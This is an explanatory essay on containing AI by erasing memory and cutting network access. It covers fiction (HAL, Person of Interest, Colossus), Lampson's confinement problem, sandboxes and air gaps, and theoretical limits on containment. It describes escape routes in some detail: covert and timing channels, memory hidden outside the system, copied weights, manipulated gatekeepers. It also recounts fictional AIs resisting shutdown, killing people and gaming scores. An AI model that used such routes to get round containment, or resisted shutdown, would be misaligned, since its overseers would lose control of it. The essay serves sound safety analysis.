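# Containing AI by removing memory and cutting network access, in fiction and in practice

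## What it means to limit an AI's memory or cut its connections

Near the end of Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut shuts down HAL 9000, the computer that controls his spacecraft, by pulling out its memory modules one by one. HAL's mind fades, and the astronaut regains command of the ship.

Removing a machine's memory and cutting its links to the outside world are both forms of containment, which means limiting the information an AI has and what it can reach or affect, whatever its goals are. Computer scientists have studied the problem for ordinary programs since the early 1970s. Writers on future AI took it up later, and developers now apply versions of it to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model has no rack of modules, so anyone who wanted to repeat the astronaut's procedure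 on one would first have to decide what counts as its memory, and there are four candidates.

### Four things called memory

A neural network's weights are the closest equivalent to what HAL lost. They are the numbers, set by training, that hold what the network has learned, from English grammar to the boiling point of ethanol. A large model has billions of them, stored in files that anybody with access can copy, so removing knowledge from one copy doesn't affect the others. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so conversations leave no trace in them.

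During a conversation, a language model can use what was said earlier because that text is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's messages, the model's own replies, and any documents or search results added during the session. Once the session ends, the model no longer has that text unless something puts it back in the window.

Persistent memory consists of notes or records that an AI system stores outside its weights and can read in later sessions. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to finish a task. The notes are usually ordinary files or database entries, so a person can open them, read them and delete a single line. This makes them the part of a present-day system most like HAL's memory modules. Deleting all of them does not change the facts stored in the weights.

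Memory can also mean hardware memory, the chip capacity that a program is allotted while it runs. It holds a working copy of the weights and the calculations in progress. Cutting the power empties it but destroys nothing the model has learned, because the weights are still on a disk. A smaller allotment may make the model slower, limit it to shorter texts or stop it from running at all, but it will not selectively remove the model's knowledge of a subject such as chemistry.

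### Why nobody can unplug a fact

Even if the weights hold the knowledge, it is hard to find and delete only those that hold the dangerous part because of how training works. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller.

Take a single layer, which turns a list of input numbers x into a list of outputs y by multiplying it by a grid of weights W. Output i is the sum of W_ij · x_j over all the inputs j. In the simplest form of training, the weight between input j and output i changes after one example by

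ΔW_ij = −η · δ_i · x_j

where η is a small step size and δ_i measures how strongly the error depends on output i. The weight moves unless δ_i or x_j happens to be zero. One sentence about ethanol therefore shifts an enormous number of weights by tiny amounts, and the next sentence, about bread, shifts many of the same ones.

Each weight in a trained network is the sum of many small adjustments from unrelated material, and a piece of knowledge is normally spread across many weights. Removing a block of weights damages many abilities a little and may still leave the target fact recoverable from the rest. Some parts of a network matter more than others for a given fact, but ordinary training does not store each subject in a separate part.

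Language models lack a removable module like HAL's, so engineers have tried several ways to limit what a model knows or can do. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has particular knowledge or abilities. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Knowledge localization tries to create such a module by training the model so that chosen knowledge collects in a known part of the weights, which developers can then remove.

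### Sandboxes, offline environments and air gaps

Disconnection also comes in degrees. The mildest form is a sandbox, a restricted software environment in which a program runs with limited access to everything else. Developers often leave a filtered connection open so that an agent can, for example, download software from approved sites but reach nothing else. The barrier is also software, and it has faults. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database for security flaws in common sandboxing products and in virtualization software, which runs one operating system inside another. Every major product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

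An offline environment also removes access to the live internet. The model works with stored or simulated web pages instead, which also lets testers repeat a test on identical material. The model still receives whatever information those pages contain, and its results still go to the people running the test. The computer running the environment may itself be online, with only a software setting preventing the model from using the connection.

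An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from every outside network. It blocks automatic data transfer, but people must still carry updates in and results out by hand. The standard definition expressly allows this, as quoted in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) from a discussion among people who write security rules for web certificates. That discussion was partly about whether to add the words "or wirelessly", which an older definition lacked. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) points out that developers may also create unintended connections to work around technical problems, and that an air gap does not protect the test data or the hardware from tampering by the system under test.

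All of these barriers leave people in contact with the AI. Cutting off that contact would contain the AI very well but make it useless, so there is always a gatekeeper, a person who talks to the contained AI and could release it or act on what it says.

Babcock and colleagues classify containment by how much it hinders developing or using the AI. Light containment burdens developers no more than an ordinary software library would, medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of work, and heavy containment severely hinders development or use. In 2016 they thought that research at the time needed only light containment and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything heavier. They expected light containment to be inadequate for systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves.

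### Containment and alignment

Alignment concerns what an AI aims to do, while containment limits what it can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using two terms that John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). "Capability control" limits an AI's abilities, for example by keeping it in a locked room, so that it poses no threat whatever its motives are. "Motivation selection" tries to give it benevolent, or at least harmless, motives. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being, are an attempt at motivation selection.

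The two can overlap. A designer might build a system whose goal is to stay within narrow limits, such as a question-answering machine that aims to work only inside its enclosure. Danaher worries that the machine's standard for a small and constrained effect on the world would have to match ours. A designer who hoped to avoid the alignment problem would then still have to solve part of it.

Containment can matter even when an AI is not hostile. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI as capable as a very clever person whose only objective is a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. If it could score higher by tampering with the computer that keeps the score than by playing the game, it would have a reason to tamper. The developers would not have intended this, and they would probably discover the mistake only by testing. But testing a capable system with unknown aims may itself be dangerous, which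 is the main reason that people who would rather rely on alignment still want containers.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues describe containment as a tool for developing systems that learn what humans value and do not resist correction, rather than as a long-term solution. They think a system with both properties would not need a container, but that developers are very unlikely to build one at the first attempt. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because both gain time during which somebody less careful may build an unconstrained system. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a well-controlled AI might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help in reaching a more stable situation.

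### Three guarantees

People who ask for containment may want different things. Some may want a guarantee that nothing harmful gets out: no private data, no copy of the weights, no interference with outside computers, and no advice that leads a person to do damage. Others may want the system to lack certain knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon, or to be unable to pursue a plan across sessions, for example by resuming on Friday something it began on Monday.

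A measure that secures one of these can leave the others unaffected. An air gap reduces what gets out, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a person at the keyboard can still ask for it. Unlearning, if it works, prevents that person from getting it, but a model with live web access may be able to look up what its developers removed. Clearing persistent memory after each session makes a long plan much harder to sustain, but an agent with broad network access can still do a lot of harm in one afternoon. The clearing also has to cover anything people save from one session and paste into the next, because that text works as memory too.

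Asking whether an AI is contained is rarely useful without specifying what it is being kept from doing or knowing. An offline test environment may be adequate for keeping an agent from interfering with real websites, but we can't infer from it what the agent knows.

### Where the ideas came from

The link between memory and isolation is older than worries about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program may do its job perfectly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson asked how to confine a program so that it can transmit information only to the customer who called it.

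Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it cannot preserve information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect the data and give it to its owner when asked. A memoryless program is confined if it also makes no calls on any other program. Lampson named this rule total isolation but judged it "quite impractical", since even the routine services of an operating system can carry information out.

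Lampson's workable version lets a confined program call other programs only if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The trusted programs must then close the remaining paths, which he sorted into three kinds: storage that an outsider can read later; legitimate channels, such as the bill, which the program's owner has every right to see; and covert channels, which were never intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on system load. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For a customer unwilling to pay for a complete block, he suggested limiting how much leaks.

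In Lampson's problem, the dishonest party is the program's owner. Twenty years later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge treated the program itself as the adversary. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) responds to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with helpful-sounding advice that led to its release.

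The prisoner in this story remembers its exchanges with its masters, so it can learn from each one and spend years on a single project. Under Lampson's rule about memory, a system would start afresh after every exchange and have to complete any scheme within one, though a fast enough mind might still have ample time. Vinge's argument against confinement is therefore weaker when the system is also denied memory, but it still has some force.

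Bostrom supplied much of the later vocabulary. In Danaher's account of the relevant chapter, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, "boxing" means restricting how an AI interacts with the world. Physical boxing confines the AI to an enclosure from which it has few ways to act on the outside. Informational boxing restricts the information that goes in and out, and in the extreme case leaves only a text terminal on which the AI can answer yes or no. "Stunting" means hampering the AI itself by running it on slow hardware, reducing its memory capacity or limiting the data it can process. Other writers, including Babcock and colleagues, treat boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing.

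Bostrom's dilemma was that stunting an AI too much leaves just another dumb piece of software, while stunting it too little leaves it able to overcome its handicap. He also doubted that restricting an AI's data would keep it ignorant, since a superintelligence given only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a great deal about the wider world. Data filtering for language models comes from the same idea but has a more modest aim, which is to withhold one dangerous subject while keeping the model generally capable. Whether that avoids the dilemma depends on how much a model can reconstruct from the remaining data, which has to be tested by experiment.

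### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Novels and films show how people have imagined containment, and a good plot can expose an assumption that engineers missed. But they don't test containment, because the writer decides whether the barrier holds. Theoretical arguments can prove that a guarantee is impossible, or that it follows, under stated assumptions, but they can't establish whether an existing machine meets those assumptions. In role-play experiments, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. A release shows that a human can persuade a gatekeeper, but a refusal is weak evidence that the same gatekeeper would resist a more persuasive machine.

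Laboratory experiments have the large advantage of measuring real models, but they cannot easily show that knowledge is gone. A model that fails every question on a removed subject may still hold knowledge that different questions, or a small amount of further training, would bring back. Researchers call this return of knowledge relearning. The record of real systems, which since 2026 includes agents that reached the internet from test environments, shows how barriers fail under working conditions. It contains only the failures that somebody noticed and disclosed, and Lampson's point about silent leaks applies to it, so a long period without reported failures is weak evidence that a barrier held. Surveys can establish what people expect of these measures and which films they have seen, but showing that the films produced the expectations requires much more evidence.

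## Memory removal and isolation in novels, film and television

Fiction writers described dismantling, wiping and confining AIs decades before engineers could try any of this on a language model. Seven of these stories, dating from 1968 to 2025, assume that an AI's knowledge is stored in removable parts and that the AI visibly declines as people remove them. They also assume that isolating an AI means keeping it in a place with a door, and that the weak point is a person. Some of these assumptions hold up much better than others for neural networks.

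### HAL's fading mind

HAL pleads for its life while the astronaut, Dave Bowman, works in near silence. Its faculties decline rapidly, starting with the most sophisticated, and it returns to a childlike state with only its earliest lessons left. An online critical essay that shares the film's title, *2001*, describes how HAL recites lines from its first demonstration program before it stops.

Training adjusts the same weights throughout, so a neural network doesn't store its early lessons beneath the later ones. A developer who wanted the younger version would have to load a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from an earlier stage of training, and the change would be complete as soon as the file loaded. Deleting weights at random can produce a gradual decline, but the text usually gets worse on every subject until it becomes gibberish, rather than returning to an earlier stage. Removing even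 one memory module from a real computer while it is running would most likely crash it.

Bowman can hear that the procedure is working. This is probably the most misleading part of the scene, because a language model that no longer produces information about a subject may still contain it.

The film's astronauts also have an unusually clear signal to act on, because HAL makes a mistake and computers in its series supposedly never do. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) calls this supposed infallibility the weakest point in the story. A program that, like HAL's, uses shortcuts to handle an enormous number of possibilities must sometimes go wrong. Language models make mistakes every day, so an operator who relied on the same signal would be removing modules constantly or, more likely, would have stopped noticing the mistakes.

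HAL's modules are removed only after it has killed four of the crew, one in open space and three in hibernation. It killed them partly because it faced disconnection. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he developed alongside the film, HAL expects to lose all its inputs and fall into an unimaginable state of unconsciousness. The film's sequel, *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984), traces the killings to officials who had given HAL contradictory orders and told it to lie. Removing the modules stopped the killings but did not address those orders.

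### The word in *Neuromancer*

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), a powerful AI is restrained by withheld knowledge rather than by memory removal. Its design bars it from knowing the word that would free it, so it needs people to supply the word and recruits a computer hacker named Case into a crew for a heist.

This is the closest any of these stories comes to data filtering, but Gibson's version is easier in one respect, because nobody can work out an arbitrary password from other knowledge. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters, and reading every chemistry textbook wouldn't narrow them down. If Bostrom was right about how much an AI could infer from related facts, a subject such as chemistry has no such protection, and developers can be much more confident of withholding a password from an AI than a whole subject.

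The restriction Gibson describes also goes beyond what a developer can deliver. Data filtering keeps a word out of a model's weights, but the model can still read the word once somebody types it into the context window. Developers could add an input filter to block it, which would work tolerably for one known string but badly for a subject that people can describe in many ways.

### Erased every midnight

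The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) treats memory in the most detail and, on the whole, the most accurately. Harold Finch, a programmer, builds a system called the Machine for the US government after the September 11 attacks, to predict terrorist attacks from surveillance footage and communications. In a scene set in 2006, the Machine reminds Finch of the anniversary of his father's death, and he begins to worry about what it might do if it came to see people as threats. He decides to delete its working memory every midnight. The Machine finds the code and pleads with him not to run it. Finch runs it anyway, and afterwards the Machine says hello and asks whether he is its administrator.

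"Zero Day", a 2013 episode, further explains Finch's reasons. The Machine had started to look after him, even altering its own code, and he thought the world needed a machine rather than a person to protect it. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2024), a recap with viewers' comments, the program deletes its memories and identity each night and restarts 1.618 seconds later. It keeps only its core code and the "relevant numbers", which identify people connected with possible terrorist attacks, according to the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki.

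Finch then discovers a data-entry company whose owner, Ernest Thornhill, has never met any of his staff. Thornhill appeared from nowhere six months earlier, opened a bank account with one cent and turned it into $20 million. His employees spend their days typing pages of apparent gibberish from old-fashioned printouts into computers. The Machine invented Thornhill, and the gibberish is its memory. It prints the pages before each midnight, and the staff type them back in the next day. The episode calls this "an external hard drive made up of people and paper".

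Finch's rule resembles the real practice of clearing an agent's persistent memory between sessions while leaving its weights unchanged. It also fails in a realistic way. Finch made his program almost memoryless, as Lampson had recommended forty years before the episode, but neglected Lampson's other worry, storage outside the program. The Machine could still reach printers, banks and a payroll.

Typists could restore an AI's notes overnight by this route, but not a neural network's weights. A typist who manages 60 words a minute for eight hours enters about 29,000 words, or some 170,000 characters. A fairly small language model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 14 billion bytes. A hundred typists would need about 800 working days to enter it once, even on the generous assumption that each character carries a full byte. But 29,000 words per typist is ample for a diary, a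 list of contacts and a plan, and an agent that reads such notes into its context window can carry on from where it left off.

The first return of memory was probably the hard part, because the Machine had to arrange it between one midnight and the next. After that, the staff came to work whether or not the Machine remembered the scheme. Deletion still had some effect. Root, a character outraged on the Machine's behalf, points out that the constant loss and reloading have all but crippled its personality. Finch had hampered the Machine but left it capable enough to get around the handicap, which is one half of Bostrom's dilemma about stunting.

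### Isolated places

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), isolation protects a computer from people. Charles Forbin designs Colossus to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. It sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a radioactive moat. These defenses are meant to keep enemies from attacking it, but they also keep its owners from doing so.

Colossus first announces that another system exists, a Soviet machine called Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree, the American president because he hopes to learn what Guardian can do. The computers start with elementary multiplication, move on to mathematics that no human can follow, and settle on a protocol that nobody else can interpret. The alarmed leaders cut the link. When they refuse to restore it, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The leaders reconnect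 them, and Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town.

No data passed while the link was down, but the disconnection failed to contain Colossus because the link was only one of the ways it could affect the world. Any machine, including a neural network, that controls something people can't do without keeps its bargaining power after they unplug the data cable. Forbin comes to see the missiles as the real source of Colossus's power, and the two governments begin secretly replacing the detonation triggers with fakes, a job they expect to take three years. Colossus has been watching them, and it detonates two missiles in their silos as a lesson, killing thousands. Limiting what a system controls is sensible, but it is far easier to do before handing over control.

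In the 2003 television version of *Battlestar Galactica*, people isolate their own computers to keep hostile machines out. The warship Galactica survives because no network connects its computers. This is the most realistic of the isolation plots, because an intruder who gets into one computer on a network can try to reach the next, while separate computers force the intruder to start again each time. This holds for any intruder, however it thinks. However, the crew must carry information between machines themselves, even through all the years when this seems like a pointless nuisance.

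James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is about a deliberate test, so it comes closest to what AI developers do now. *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, a reader's essay on Daily Kos, summarizes most of the plot. The computers that manage human affairs have been upgraded to teach themselves. When a survey crew on the moon asks what resources are available for reshaping some ground, the system carries out its own solution, which works but nearly kills people. Raymond Dyer, who worked on the technology, has to find out whether a more capable version would be safe. He remembers a space station where biologists did research too risky for Earth, and suggests doing the same with AI.

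The authorities take over a nearly finished orbital city and put an AI named Spartacus in charge of it. Dyer's team program Spartacus with a survival instinct, according to FictionDB's entry for *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. They then attack the station in a series of escalating tests to see how the AI responds. If they lose control of it, they can in theory shut it down and destroy the station. Dark Horse's summary of a manga adaptation, also titled *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, raises the possibility of Spartacus taking the fight to Earth instead.

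Dyer's comparison with biology works well for physical spread but less well for information. A written report on a virus can't infect its readers, though it may help someone misuse the virus. An AI's output can include advice or programs that do harm when people use them, and people leaving the station may take that output home. Distance does little to prevent this, and would do no more with a language model.

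Hogan also recognizes that a realistic test is dangerous. Spartacus has repair drones and factories because the system that goes into use on Earth will have them too. Harmless equipment would make the test safer but leave Dyer guessing how the real system would behave. Daily Kos describes life on the station as rather pleasant at first, and a team that had only watched for a while might have approved the system. Trouble starts when people disrupt its work, reasonably arguing that disruptions are inevitable in real life. Spartacus doesn't understand the disruptions and only slowly realizes that somebody is causing them. Each side tries to block the other, the conflict escalates, and people die.

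The design is flawed, though, because the team gives Spartacus an instinct to survive and then threatens its survival. A violent response mostly shows how a system with that instinct behaves under attack, and would be weak evidence of how an AI without it would behave. Present-day tests that put a model under artificial pressure have the same problem.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) ends with an AI trapped in an offline store. (Its predecessor, *Dead Reckoning*, matters more for its reported influence on American policy, as does *WarGames*.) The trap depends on the AI being in only one place. But a computer moves a file to another disk by copying it and then deleting the original, and it can make more copies first. Capturing one set of weights therefore contains an AI only if no other copies exist. *Person of Interest* is more realistic about this, since its Machine stops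 working in the final episode and later restores itself from a satellite.

An unplugged disk contains an AI very well because the AI isn't running, but this also means the AI can't do anything useful. The danger returns when someone connects the disk to a computer, and many of these plots depend on someone doing so.

### The person at the door

Two of the machines beg the person in charge to spare their memory, but Bowman keeps pulling out modules and Finch runs his code. Most of the people who do help a machine are not responding to a plea. Gibson's AI recruits a crew for a job, Thornhill's typists take wages from an employer they have never seen, and the leaders in *Colossus* give in to missiles. These examples show more kinds of human weakness than Vinge's prisoner, who slowly persuades its masters, and are more useful for that reason. Training a gatekeeper to resist persuasion would not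 have stopped the typists, who did not know they were working for an AI.

This assumption applies well to neural networks, because any useful system has people who act on its output. The stories are misleading because they present the person as almost the only weak point. Real barriers also have faults, as Babcock and colleagues found, and an agent can reach the internet through a faulty setting without deceiving or bribing anyone.

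The door is also partly a fictional invention. An air gap has something like a door, but a sandbox on an online computer is only a set of rules, and one wrong rule can leave it open from the first day. There may never be a moment when someone opens it, so a guard watching for that moment may not notice that the sandbox is already open.

### Does removing memory wrong the machine?

Dennett takes HAL's side in an imaginary trial. He argues that Bowman's decision was morally loaded but was assault rather than murder, in the words of Dennett and Stork, "rendering HAL indefinitely comatose against his will". Bowman moved the memory boxes out of HAL's reach without smashing them, so someone could later put them back. HAL is running again in the sequel, which supports Dennett's argument.

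By this standard, switching off a language model is mild, since the weights remain unchanged on disk. Deleting every copy would be like smashing the boxes. Unlearning is somewhere in between, because it changes one copy of the model and developers can keep the original. What Finch does is worse than what Bowman does, partly because Finch means each night's deletion to be permanent. Even if both commit assault, Bowman has a far better excuse, because he is disabling something that has just killed four people and tried to kill him, while Finch is taking a precaution against what the Machine may become.

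All this assumes that HAL is somebody who can be assaulted. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, is one. Dennett thinks moral responsibility also requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. HAL seems to have these. For example, it notices that it is puzzled and complains that it can't put certain suspicions out of its mind.

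But Dennett's test concerns whether HAL can be guilty of something, which is separate from whether HAL can be wronged. People can wrong a newborn baby, for example, even though it can't commit murder. Whether HAL feels anything seems to matter more here, and Dennett is noncommittal about that. When HAL says "I'm afraid", it may be producing a stock phrase that its programmers attached to the situation, or it may have internal states that redirect its attention and reorder its priorities much as fear does in people. In the second case, Dennett thinks nobody could truthfully say whether the emotions are real.

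People who doubt that present AI systems can be harmed prefer something like the first reading. A language model has learned how frightened people talk from an enormous amount of human writing, so it could produce a moving plea whether or not it felt anything. Sceptics can add that audiences are poor judges of whether a machine can be harmed. One viewer in the MetaFilter discussion felt that Finch had been unspeakably cruel to the Machine, and another compared viewers' attachment to it with their feelings for Wilson, the volleyball in *Cast Away*. If viewers can grieve for a volleyball, their grief for HAL is mainly evidence of good writing. And if the machine can't be hurt, giving up a safety measure for its sake endangers people without benefiting anyone.

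The sceptics are right that pleading is weak evidence of feeling when the system has learned from human pleas. The system could still feel something, but its words can't settle whether it does. Taking possible harm to the system seriously conflicts with safety, because the case for containing a system is strongest when nobody knows what it wants.

The conflict is sharper for some measures than for others. Developers can make unlearning reversible, in Dennett's sense, by archiving the original weights, though they then have to store and guard the copy. They could do the same with an agent's notes. A general rule against erasing memory would be much harder to follow. A chatbot normally loses the contents of its context window when a session ends, so users would break the rule every time they finished a conversation. Either this is an enormous moral problem, or losing memory isn't wrong in itself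 and matters only to a being with some stake in keeping it. HAL appears to have such a stake, while a chatbot that has just converted a recipe to metric units probably doesn't. The case is less clear for an agent that has kept notes on one project for a year.

Disconnecting a machine may also affect people. Stork asks whether it would be ethical to disconnect a talking care robot from the bedside of a lonely old person. Even someone who firmly doubts that robots have feelings could object, because the patient would lose a companion.

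Dennett also suggests that HAL may not have understood that disconnection was reversible, in which case its trainers might deserve some blame for not telling it. This bears on safety as well as ethics, because a machine that wants to go on existing has less reason to fight a pause that it expects to wake from. Dennett recognizes, however, that if HAL believed its coma would endanger the mission, and cared about the mission more than anything else, knowing that someone could revive it later would have given it no reason to let Bowman near the modules.

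## Theoretical arguments about whether containment can hold

Some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that no barrier can hold against a sufficiently capable AI. They often argue that a useful AI must let information out, or that no program can recognize every harmful program. Both arguments are sound, but they establish less than people often think.

### Why a useful box leaks

The philosopher David Chalmers considered an AI confined to a simulated world from which no information reaches ours. He thought a truly leakproof version "impossible, or at least pointless", as quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020). A system is fully leakproof only if nobody outside learns anything from it, but anyone who uses or even watches it learns something. A fully leakproof AI is therefore one that nobody uses or watches, and there is little reason to build one.

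The claim that containment is impossible depends partly on physics. A running computer emits faint radio waves, for example, and an AI could in principle alter them by varying its calculations. Shielding against this exists, but Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that it was mainly a military technology. The claim that containment is pointless doesn't depend on physics, and it is the one that matters to anyone who wants useful work from the AI.

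Chalmers's argument shows only that a useful AI must let some information out. Yampolskiy goes much further, concluding that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. But a bank also has to let money out, and that doesn't make vaults useless. We need to know how much information gets out and what effects it can have.

### Counting the bits

The amount has a simple upper limit. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. If an AI gives n answers of b bits each, the whole exchange carries at most n × b bits, so it can distinguish at most

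2^(n × b)

different messages. Twenty yes/no answers distinguish 1,048,576 messages, or about a million. At eight bits per character, the same twenty bits would spell two and a half letters of ordinary text.

This limit holds however clever the AI is, which is rare among safety measures. An AI that can only answer yes or no can't deliver a long emotional appeal or smuggle out its own weights. At one answer per second, it would take about 3,500 years to send out a seven-billion-weight model that fills 112 billion bits. Babcock and colleagues accept that restricting an AI to a small number of multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but they count this as heavy containment.

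Twenty bits can still be useful if the person asking supplies the possible answers. A chemist with a list of a million candidate medicines could use twenty yes-or-no answers to pick out one of them. The AI can't add anything to the list, so the worst it can do is choose the most harmful compound on it, but that could be a poison that looks like a medicine. The bound on how much an AI can tell us doesn't limit the harm we do by believing it. An engineer who asks whether a bridge is safe to open needs only one bit, and a wrong yes could kill hundreds of people.

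It's also easy to undercount the bits. If the AI can decline to answer, each reply has three possible values, and twenty replies can distinguish about 3.5 billion messages. If the gatekeeper can tell in which second of a minute a reply arrives, the timing can add almost six bits per reply. These are covert channels of the kind that worried Lampson, and releasing every answer at a fixed time would close the timing channel. The count must also include every session, since twenty answers a day amount to 7,300 a year. Capping the answers doesn't reduce the information the AI receives from the gatekeeper's questions.

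### A proof about harmful programs

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made a more technical argument that total containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can compute. The argument attracted a lot of press attention that year. It starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or go on forever. People can often answer this for a particular program, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program and every input. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

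Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm humans. They prove that there is no such procedure:

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
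2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. Running T hurts nobody, because T only calculates. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever, because then it never reaches the second routine.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer tells us whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

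This much is correct, and it follows closely from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 about almost any question concerning a program's behaviour. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. Checking the machine would then mean checking arbitrary programs, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

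### What the proof leaves open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that developers don't need to check arbitrary programs because they are interested in particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

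An example from Alfonseca and colleagues' own paper supports this reply. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols possible for its number of internal states before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the five-state case was still open. About 40 machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

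CSER's point about particular programs isn't quite enough, because a single program can be unpredictable in Turing's sense if its job is to run whatever other program it receives. Alfonseca and colleagues included their extra assumption for this reason. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that even an AI better than humans at every ordinary task wouldn't need to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, as Turing observed, but people choose their calculations for reasons. CSER concedes that real AI systems may still be very hard to predict.

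A simpler objection is that containment doesn't have to involve prediction. A prison cell holds a prisoner whatever he would do outside. The paper's definition requires a container to prevent every harmful action and permit every harmless one, so the container must tell them apart without error. A barrier that blocks all actions prevents all harm, and it fails the definition only because it also blocks harmless actions. The proof therefore doesn't rule out barriers that block some harmless actions to be safe, as most real barriers do.

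The extra assumption also presupposes that the machine can affect people, which disconnection is supposed to prevent. If a machine has no way to affect people, its language has no operation that harms them. Step 3 itself depends on successful isolation, since T is harmless only because a Turing machine is, in the paper's words, "isolated from the external world". Real computers also differ from Turing's because they have finite memory and their owners can impose a time limit. If HaltHarm may run for only an hour, running T by itself for an hour will show whether the harmful routine would start.

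The proof becomes somewhat more relevant when people act on what the AI tells them, because the harmful operation can then be advice. No filter can sort a general-purpose AI's advice perfectly in every possible case. Alfonseca and colleagues say the best we can hope for in practice is an arbitrarily small error rate, but not zero. This claim is much milder than their paper's title, and it applies to most safety engineering. They remark that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but computability theory doesn't settle the question.

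Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the undecidability result and suggest designing around it by building an AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned and guaranteeing that it eventually stops. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to the general strategy of relying on finite machines that always stop. One can check a fixed finite system, though this may take impractically long. But a system that rewrites itself becomes a different system, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite.

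The natural response is to forbid the system to rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this would work but thinks the system would lose its generality, because an AI that has stopped changing is narrow. That seems too strong, since a language model can answer questions about tax law, poetry and plumbing without any change to its weights. The objection applies better to the way developers work. They replace their models every few months, and anything proved about the old model would have to be proved again for the new one.

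### Containers for testing

In a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The main difficulty is that a clever enough oracle could use its answers to manipulate the person asking, as people playing the AI have done in role-play games about AI boxes.

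An oracle in regular service has to stay contained for years. Babcock and colleagues want containers mainly for testing, until developers have systems that don't need them. Containing an AI for a test is easier because the test can last a week and involve only trained staff, but testing is also when people know the AI least well.

The container that Babcock and colleagues specified in 2016 extends Lampson's rule about memory to hardware. After each test, the operators should be able to restore the equipment to a pristine state. The AI must not be able to leave information for its successor in free disk space or rewrite firmware, the basic software built into a device. Tests that run at the same time must not be able to communicate. The logs must record what the AI actually computed, not just what it presents to its developers. No software available then met all the requirements, but Babcock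 and colleagues thought a combination of existing tools could go a considerable way toward meeting them.

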